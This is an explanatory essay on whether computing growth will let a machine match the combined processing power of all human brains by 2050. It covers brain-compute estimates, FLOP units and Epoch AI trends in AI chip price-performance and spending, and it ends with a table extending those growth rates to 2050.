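# Extending computing growth to 2050, and what a machine matching all human brains could be used for

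## The question and the quantities it depends on

The amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown by large factors every decade for more than a century. For much of that time, forecasters have extended this trend to predict the year a machine would match the human brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2001) predicted that by 2050, $1,000 of computing would equal the processing power of all human brains combined. He estimated how many calculations one brain performs each second, multiplied by ten billion people, and projected the price of computing forward until $1,000 bought that many.

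A forecast like this gives a quantity of computing but not what people would do with it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised that question in *What Will Big Brains Do?*. He observed that people readily accept that computers will become millions of times faster, yet even AI experts find it very hard to describe what a smarter computer would be like. They usually say it would think faster, then can't think of anything else. Kelly proposed learning from the brains bigger than ours and intelligences unlike ours that already exist. A more pedestrian approach is to calculate how much computing each proposed use needs, such as running AI models or simulating the weather, and how much it would gain from more.

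"Human-scale brainpower" can mean the computing needed to do the work of one brain or of all living brains together. A reasonable central value for one brain is 10^15 operations per second, though the range around it is wide. For eight billion people, the total is 8 × 10^24. (Kurzweil assumed 2 × 10^16 per brain and a larger population, which makes his total 25 times higher.) A single AI chip already performs about 10^15 operations per second, so on the central value, the computing for one brain is within reach. The 2050 date refers to all brains together, so the target is 8 × 10^24 operations per second.

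### Units of computing

The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.14 × 0.002. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to do that much work, while 1.5 million such chips would need about four days if they were all running at full speed throughout.

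A figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) the computer uses to hold each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal places, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), and newer chips also offer shorter formats that are faster but less exact. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip sold in large numbers since 2023, runs at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 16 bits it runs at about half that speed, or almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, so quoting the 8-bit speed instead roughly doubles the headline figure for the same machine.

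Kurzweil's curve of "calculations per second" does not measure the same thing as a curve of FLOP/s. From 2000 on, his curve assumes the kind of calculation that an artificial neural network performs at each connection, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional computer's calculations.

Because AI chips differ so much, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Converting this count to 16-bit FLOP/s requires assuming that other chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, which is only roughly right. The count also uses peak speeds from the manufacturers' specifications, and real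 work often runs well below them because chips wait for data from memory and from one another.

Price-performance is the FLOP/s that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold at the end of 2025 provide about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, where bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits.

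AI developers use their computing mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing large amounts of data, and it ends after a certain number of FLOP. Inference runs the finished model and continues for as long as people use it. OpenAI uses its chips for both, and its inference serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The owner of a large machine can use the same FLOP/s to train a better model or to run more copies of an existing one.

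### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal period. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At this rate, a sum that bought 100 units of computing at the start would buy 149 after one year, 222 after two and 331 after three. Performance per dollar would double every 1.7 years (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.49). Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

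The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the rate at 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months. Part of the increase comes from better price-performance, and most of the rest comes from buyers spending more. Over ten years, growth of 49% a year multiplies a quantity by 54, while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by about 9,500.

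The 2.5-fold rate describes growth in additions, the computing power that arrives in a given period. The stock is all the computing power in operation at a date, and it can grow at a different rate for some time. Suppose yearly additions run 1, 2.5 and 6.25, and nothing wears out. The stock then goes from 1 to 3.5 to 9.75, so it grows 3.5-fold and then 2.8-fold, while additions grow 2.5-fold each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates a similar difference for 2025, when the world's stock tripled while newly installed computing was 2.7 times that of 2024.

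### Three meanings of "the machine"

Kurzweil's claim is about the computing power that $1,000 buys, but retellings can easily leave out the price. Leonhard's *Preparing for the Singularity* reports Kurzweil's prediction as a single computer that may match all human brains combined by 2050, without mentioning its cost. That computer could be the largest installation anyone has built. Other writers mean every computer in the world. *Dimensions of the One Machine* (2007), a post on Kelly's blog The Technium, treated 1.2 billion personal computers, 2.7 billion mobile phones and everything else online as one planetary machine. Kelly rated it at about one human brain and expected it to overtake humanity between 2020 and 2040.

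At late-2025 price-performance, $1,000 corresponds to about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little under a tenth of a brain-equivalent. This is a fraction of a chip, so it can't be bought on its own. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, including the card or module but not the server.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Some of those chips were not yet running and some will have failed, so fewer are in operation. The count also leaves out the phones and personal computers that Kelly included.

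| "The machine" | Peak FLOP/s at 16 bits | Factor short of 8 × 10^24 | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 9 × 10^13 | 90 billion | 36 |
| Largest single installation | 1.5 × 10^21 | 5,300 | 12 |
| All AI chips sold | 1.5 × 10^22 | 530 | 9 |

The choice between these meanings can matter more than any dispute about the brain. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has about 17 million times the computing power that $1,000 buys, a difference of 24 doublings. At the present doubling time for price-performance, it would take about four decades for $1,000 to buy that much. The $1,000 machine improves only when chips provide more computing power per dollar, whereas the largest installation and the world's stock also grow when people spend more, so the three will reach any given total on quite different dates.

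The world's stock of chips is the first of the three to reach any given total, but the least like a single machine. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and the chips run many unrelated jobs. A use that needs all the processors to exchange results constantly could not simply use the whole stock.

### From a brain estimate to a date

The forecast is a short chain of arithmetic. Multiply the brain-equivalent by the population to get the target. Divide the target by the computing power of the chosen machine today. Count the doublings in that ratio, and multiply by the time each doubling takes:

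years to wait = doubling time × log₂ (brain-equivalent × population ÷ present computing power)

The number of doublings needed depends on the logarithm of the brain-equivalent, so errors in that estimate change the date relatively little. If the true value were ten times higher, reaching it would take 3.3 more doublings, which is two and a half years at a doubling time of nine months and nearly six years at 1.7 years. Kurzweil defended his estimate on the same grounds, arguing that an error of orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years. This is correct as long as doublings stay quick. The total wait is proportional to the doubling time, so if each doubling takes twice as long, the wait is also twice as long.

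The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. That time could lengthen if engineers run out of ways to cut the energy used per operation, or if electricity, money or chip factories cannot keep up. A date that ignores these limits holds only if none of them matters. Even a date that accounts for them leaves Kelly's question open, because different uses have different requirements. Some need a fixed number of FLOP, which a slower machine could supply by running longer. Others, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, are useful only if the machine finishes in time.

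### Computing power and ability

Equal FLOP/s do not imply equal ability, partly because a brain does not perform floating-point operations. A brain-equivalent is the number of FLOP/s assumed to be enough to do a brain's tasks. If we instead counted the arithmetic that people consciously do, computers would have overtaken humanity long ago. If a person needs eight minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, eight billion people working at once would manage about 17 million multiplications a second, while an ordinary laptop does billions.

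The assumption also concerns only hardware. Kurzweil said that matching the capacity of the brain, or of whole nations of brains, would not automatically produce human levels of capability. He considered the hardware necessary but thought the software was just as critical. In Scientific American, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match one brain's processing power by around 2020 and that the software of intelligence would be largely mastered by 2029.

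Recent prices show how much software can improve AI ability without better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected current and historical prices for running AI models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.5-fold a year over roughly the same period, so most of the fall must come from better algorithms and from economic forces such as competition between sellers. Prices do not translate directly into operations, but an H100 bought in 2023 has the same FLOP/s today and can run much better models.

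The answer also depends on which ability one has in mind. Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is a bundle of different kinds of cognition. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and a pocket calculator excels at arithmetic and nothing else. On this view, adding FLOP/s to a machine will improve some of its abilities a great deal and others hardly at all. That seems right for squirrels and calculators, but less obviously right for AI models that handle language, mathematics and programming within one system, where extra training has tended to improve many abilities together.

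The mismatch can also favour the machine. A person who learns French cannot copy the skill to anyone else, but Kurzweil pointed out that one computer can pass what it has learned to billions of others at once. However, eight billion copies of one model would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, without the variety that eight billion people have from leading separate lives.

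## How much computing a human brain represents

The target of 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s rests on the assumption that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do one brain's tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He gave an under 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He cautioned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that his own training is in philosophy.

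Estimates based on the brain give an amount of computing that should be enough to do the brain's work, but they don't establish the minimum. If a program that imitates the brain's signalling can do this work with 10^15 FLOP/s, a more efficient program might do it with far fewer.

### Scaling up from a part of the brain

One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to start with a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers can already reproduce, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions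 to detect each edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

Multiplying by 100,000 is shaky because the factor depends on how one measures size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13, a tenth of his later figure. Carlsmith compared several measures. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Depending on the measure, scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

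The figure for the retina is probably too low as well. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adapts to enormous changes in light level, anticipates motion and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Neuroscientists have trained neural networks to predict the signals real retinas send, and these networks use much more computing. Carlsmith estimated that two of them, scaled up to a whole retina, would use 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. He gave these numbers little weight because nobody had tried to find the smallest network that would work, and because reproducing every signal from the retina may take more computing than extracting the same useful information from an image.

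Another estimate starts from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that labels photographs about as accurately as a person on a standard test, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. To extend this to a whole brain, Carlsmith guessed what share of the brain does this job and how much larger the network would have to be to match human vision fully. His middle guesses were 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and a network that needs 100 times as much computing, which give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He described the inputs as "very made-up", and the visual cortex (the part of the brain that handles sight) does much besides labelling pictures. The calculation is still a weak check, because the guesses would have to be rather extreme to push the answer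 far above 10^17.

### Counting synapses

The most common way to estimate how much computing a brain does is to count signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. If that voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too.

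Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 comes from this kind of count. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections, and 200 calculations per second at every connection. The 200 is the weakest of his inputs. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second in bursts, but their average rate is far lower because spikes use energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If we replace Kurzweil's 200 with one spike per second, his estimate falls to 10^14.

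Carlsmith's own version multiplies three quantities:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for one brain | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's, and the middle column is the midpoint of each range in orders of magnitude. The number of synapses is based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Multiplying the first two rows gives the number of spikes that cross synapses every second, which is about 10^14 using the middle values.

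The low value of one FLOP per spike comes from treating the synapse as a stored number. When a spike arrives, the computer adds that number to the receiving neuron's voltage, and one addition is one FLOP. The high value of 100 also covers the way a synapse's effect builds and fades over some milliseconds, which one researcher estimates at 40 FLOP, and the changes in strength that make up learning. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be enough, since synapses seem to have only a limited number of distinguishable strengths. At 8 bits an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so using the middle values, a single chip could do the raw arithmetic of two brains.

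In the table, the number of synapses and the firing rate each span one order of magnitude, and the FLOP per spike spans two. Better microscopes and recordings should narrow the uncertainty about synapses and firing rates. The FLOP per spike is harder to estimate because it depends on which biological details matter for doing the brain's tasks, and disagreement about this accounts for most of the much higher estimates. For example, if a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond whether or not a spike arrived, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second.

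Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs, could raise the figure much further. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to reproduce a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network that succeeded had seven layers and needed about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, a brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But the network had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes very precisely, and a smaller network might also have worked. Carlsmith adds that predicting a system can take far more computing than the system itself could do. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though nobody could use the hurricane as one.

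A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A simple spiking model needs about 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, needs about 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks it includes more detail than the brain's tasks require. He also thinks the brain's other signalling routes, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and non-neuronal cells, would add little to the total. Most act slowly or affect whole groups of cells at once, so a model would not have to update them often.

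Some evidence points to a budget below 10^13. In recordings from living animals, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons seems to follow only about ten underlying variables. If the brain uses large groups of unreliable cells to represent a single quantity, a computer could store that quantity once without simulating each cell. Carlsmith found the arguments for smaller budgets more persuasive than those for larger ones, and said he would have investigated this possibility next with more time.

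### A ceiling from the brain's energy supply

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so the brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two numbers and leaves one, which erases at least eight bits. A perfect conventional computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could therefore perform at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

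This would be a firm ceiling on the brain-equivalent if the brain worked by performing FLOP, but it may not, and in principle a machine can carry out long computations while erasing very few bits. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed took that possibility seriously. Others were confident that matching the brain would take far fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits it erases per second, partly because living cells are noisy and inefficient compared with the physical limit. Carlsmith largely deferred to this second group, which is one reason he gives requirements above 10^21 FLOP/s so little probability.

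### Memory and communication

A brain might also be hard to match for reasons largely unrelated to arithmetic. Its synapses store what it has learned in the same place where they process signals, while a computer must move data between its memory and its processors. When chips spend much of their time waiting for data, adding more FLOP/s does not help. Carlsmith accepts that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling.

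A single H100 chip has enough arithmetic for one brain, but by a rough calculation it could have far too little memory. If each of 3 × 10^14 synapses needs one byte (eight bits) of storage, a brain's connection strengths fill 300 terabytes. An H100 typically comes with 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding them would take nearly 4,000 chips. Reading one byte for each of the 10^14 spikes that cross synapses every second would require 100 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 30 times what one H100 provides. Storage could be less of a problem for AI models, because many copies running at once can share a single set of stored numbers, while eight billion different brains would each need their own.

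Computer memory has already limited brain simulations. Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist who built a very large one, would have needed about 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* estimates the brain's communication performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. If synapses are the links, a brain follows one each time a spike crosses it. With about 2 to 3 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, AI Impacts gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. It converts this to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s using the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS found in a small number of computers.

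The estimate based on communication is not fully independent of the other estimates, because it starts from the same count of synapses and spikes. It adds the fact that computers have a lot of arithmetic capacity for each unit of communication. A computer built like those in the sample that matched the brain's communication would have about 10^16 FLOP/s or more, but much of that capacity might go unused.

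Carlsmith's reply to the whole objection is that even a computer with ample memory and bandwidth must still perform the operations in the time available. His estimates isolate that requirement by assuming the other resources are in place, so they don't predict which actual machines could match a brain. The reply seems right, but it also means a machine that reaches 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s could still have far too little memory.

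### Emulating a brain

A whole brain emulation simulates a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. It needs far more computing than a machine that only has to do the same tasks, because the emulation has to follow the brain's own mechanism, while the other machine can use any method that works.

The gap is easy to see with a computer chip, where we know both numbers. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors (tiny switches) and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith also mentions a real case, in which programmers simulated an old processor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. Their computer's clock was about a thousand times faster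 than the 6502's, but the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original's speed.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing needed at different levels of biological detail:

| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
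| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals within each cell | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | The condition of the cell's molecular machinery | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in a workshop on emulation considered the spiking, electrophysiology and metabolome levels the most plausible. The computing estimates for these levels differ by seven orders of magnitude, so even people who had thought hard about emulation were not close to agreeing on how much computing it would require. They were also unlikely to be a representative group of neuroscientists. The estimates are rough too. Carlsmith points out that the method used for the other levels would apparently give 10^19 for a spiking network, ten times the published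 value.

Builders of brain simulations have arrived at similar numbers. A team that simulated part of the cortex estimated in 2009 that simulating a whole human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who led large brain simulation projects, also gave 10^18 for a very detailed model, but in 2018 he estimated that simulating every molecule in real time would take about 4 × 10^29. An exascale supercomputer performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s, which in theory puts it at the threshold for a spiking simulation of a whole brain. Colossus 2 has a peak of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is 1,500 times that threshold and about a seventh of what the electrophysiology level requires. However, simulations often need more than 16 bits, and these comparisons ignore memory.

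To emulate a brain, a simulation must match its connections and cell properties as well as its number of neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations. He does not think FLOP/s were the main obstacle, since simulating such a small network needs little computing. Researchers still lacked measurements of how the individual cells respond, which more computing cannot supply.

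### Adding eight billion brains together

The table below multiplies the low, central and high values for one brain by a world population of eight billion. It compares the totals with the peak 16-bit speed of Colossus 2 and of all AI chips sold.

| FLOP/s per brain | All humanity | Multiple of Colossus 2 | Multiple of all AI chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 53 | 5 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 5,300 | 530 |
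| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 530,000 | 53,000 |

At the low value, the AI chips already sold are within a factor of about five of the total for all human brains. The high value is 13 doublings above the low one. Emulating everyone's brain at the electrophysiology level would take 8 × 10^31 FLOP/s, ten million times the central target.

The combined computing power of all human brains may not be a meaningful quantity. People duplicate much of one another's knowledge. Hundreds of millions have separately learned to read the same language, and each stores that skill in their own synapses, whereas a machine could store it once. People also communicate very slowly, exchanging a few words per second in conversation while around 10^14 spikes cross synapses in each person's brain each second. Eight billion brains are therefore very different from one brain eight billion times as large, or from a machine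 with the same total FLOP/s and fast connections between its parts.

The sum does make sense as a measure of work done in parallel. A thousand surgeons with identical training can operate on a thousand patients at once because each of them has the necessary knowledge. A machine replacing them would need enough computing to do the work of all thousand at the same time, even if it stored their shared knowledge only once. In this sense, the total for all humanity is the capacity to run eight billion human-sized workloads at once, if software exists to do them.

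Most questions about what such a machine could achieve concern far fewer people than all of humanity. Suppose ten million people worldwide work in scientific research. At the central value of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, their brains add up to 10^22 FLOP/s, about two-thirds of the peak speed of the AI chips already sold. If raw computing were the limit on research, those chips should already rival the world's scientists. The total also leaves out much of what makes scientists productive, such as their varied training, their instruments and the results they inherit from earlier generations.

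## The growth trends, and the error in extending them to 2050

At the central estimate for one brain, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double 36 times to match all human brains together, and the world's AI chips would have to double nine times. Published growth rates for computing range from 17% a year to fivefold a year, so the time a doubling takes depends on which rate one picks. Most of these rates are probably accurate for the quantity they describe, but forecasters go wrong when they apply one quantity's growth rate to another, or extend three years of fast growth for another 24.

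### Two centuries of cheaper calculation

The economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculators to modern computers, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He measures speed relative to a person working by hand, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Performance has improved since manual calculation by a factor between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison.

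Nearly all of that gain came after 1940. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs claimed that its adding machine let a clerk do nine minutes of work in a minute and a half, only a sixfold gain. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated that growth averaged 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, after perhaps a tenfold improvement in the whole century before the Second World War. Nordhaus's 2002 revision gives 30 to 35% a year for the twentieth century as a whole.

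The series measures how fast machines complete standard tasks, but the tasks change over time. Up to about 1944 the task is addition. After that, Nordhaus used formulas that combine calculating speed with memory and word length, and for recent decades he used sets of complex test programs. No single test covers the whole period, so the figure in the trillions comes from a chain of comparisons between neighbouring generations of machines. Nordhaus left out software and communications, which he thought had contributed a great deal.

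A later study, Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, even counting new types of chip and cloud computing, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

Moore's law is narrower, covering only the number of components on a chip and not their speed or price. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. People could treat the law as one about computing power because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. In the 38-year price record used in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, so a dollar bought 65% more transistors each year.

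Chip designers now get much of their improvement in other ways. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second on a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip most AI runs on) rose only about 20% a year. Tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, and shorter number formats added to this. Epoch AI estimated that speed per chip at a fixed precision of 16 bits rose 36% a year. Some of these gains cannot continue for long. Designers can shorten numbers from 16 bits to 8, and then to 4, but that leaves very little to cut.

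Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than price. Epoch AI found that FLOP/s per watt doubled every 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning, while FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. If both trends ran for 24 years, a watt would supply 256 times as much computing and a dollar about 2,800 times as much. Each dollar of hardware would then draw about 11 times as much power, so the energy trend matters even when forecasting only price. That trend depends on how much further CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all chips today, can reduce the energy of each operation.

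### Performance per dollar: 49% or 37% a year?

Epoch AI currently estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). For each quarter, it divides the total performance of all AI chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance in bit-operations, so handling numbers half as long twice as fast does not count as an improvement. The data cover the twelve quarters from 2023 through 2025.

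The data cover only three years, and progress was uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were still spending mostly on Nvidia's H100 generation. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. The estimated growth rate also depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or about 40% a year, but Epoch AI gets 49% from the same data by fitting a curve through all twelve quarters.

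The average also depends on whose chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e provides 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. This is partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If the whole market moved to chips priced like Google's, measured price-performance would rise 2.6-fold without any technical progress, but this could happen only once.

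Epoch AI's earlier figure was 37% a year. For that kind of estimate, Epoch AI took the release prices of the leading GPUs, added each chip's share of the cost of an eight-chip server, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. This older method compares the best chip of one generation with the best of the next. The newer method measures what the average dollar bought, including older models still on sale and chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It leaves out the server cost and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices.

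The short period since 2023 probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That is also growth of about 49% a year over nine years. The server costs and the choice of price index may therefore explain a good part of the difference, although a comparison of two chips isn't enough to be sure.

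The difference may not be real, since 37% lies just inside the newer estimate's confidence interval. Other estimates are lower. Rahman (2024) put his in his title, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, and a comparison table in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* includes a trend of only 17% a year, which means doubling every 4.4 years. A range of 37% to 49% seems a fair summary of recent progress in AI chips, with some chance that the true long-run rate is nearer 30%.

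### How much of the growth is spending

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in its accounts.

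Estimates that include 2023 are higher. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data from January, estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put growth over one year at 2.6-fold. It also put growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold, using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

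The amount of computing sold is the money spent multiplied by the computing each dollar buys, so its growth splits into two factors. The table shows yearly totals of Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
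| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.63-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

Spending accounted for most of the growth in 2024, while better chips accounted for slightly more than half in 2025. Over the two years, spending rose fivefold and performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock of chips in operation eventually grows at the same rate, so its growth depends on the same two factors.

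The largest machines show a similar split over a longer period. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while their cost has doubled every 13 months, or grown 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar has therefore improved by about 33% a year, close to the older estimates for GPUs.

Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending grows 1.68-fold a year, a rate that cannot last for decades. Starting from $196 billion in 2025, spending would pass the present output of the world economy, which is well over $100 trillion a year, in about twelve years. After 24 years it would have grown 250,000-fold, to roughly 400 times that output. Long before then, spending on chips would have to slow until it grew no faster than the economy. Buyers may already be under some strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined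 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Performance per dollar has no such budget limit. If engineers keep finding ways to make computing cheaper, the same budget buys more each year without taking anything from the rest of the economy. Nordhaus's record shows that this can go on for at least 60 years. Physical or manufacturing limits could still stop it, but nobody can work out when from a budget.

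The largest single installation can grow faster than the world's total stock of computing for a while by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Planned growth looks slower. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2 now. That would be a doubling roughly every 11 months if nothing larger opens first.

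The computing used to train a frontier language model has grown even faster, fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives four- to fivefold a year for notable models since 2010. Developers bought better chips, used more of them at once and trained for longer. If a training run grows fivefold a year while sales of computing grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's computing doubles every year. Grok 4 took roughly a thousandth of what all the AI chips sold could do in a year at peak speed. At these rates, a single training run would occupy every AI chip in the world after about ten more years.

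### What 24 years of growth would multiply

The table extends each rate unchanged from 2026 to 2050.

| Series | Growth per year | Multiple after 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar, slow estimate | 17% | 44 |
| FLOP/s per watt, machine-learning GPUs | 26% | 256 |
| Chip performance per dollar, Rahman | 30% | 540 |
| Chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI's earlier figure | 37% | 1,900 |
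| Chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI's current figure | 49% | 14,000 |
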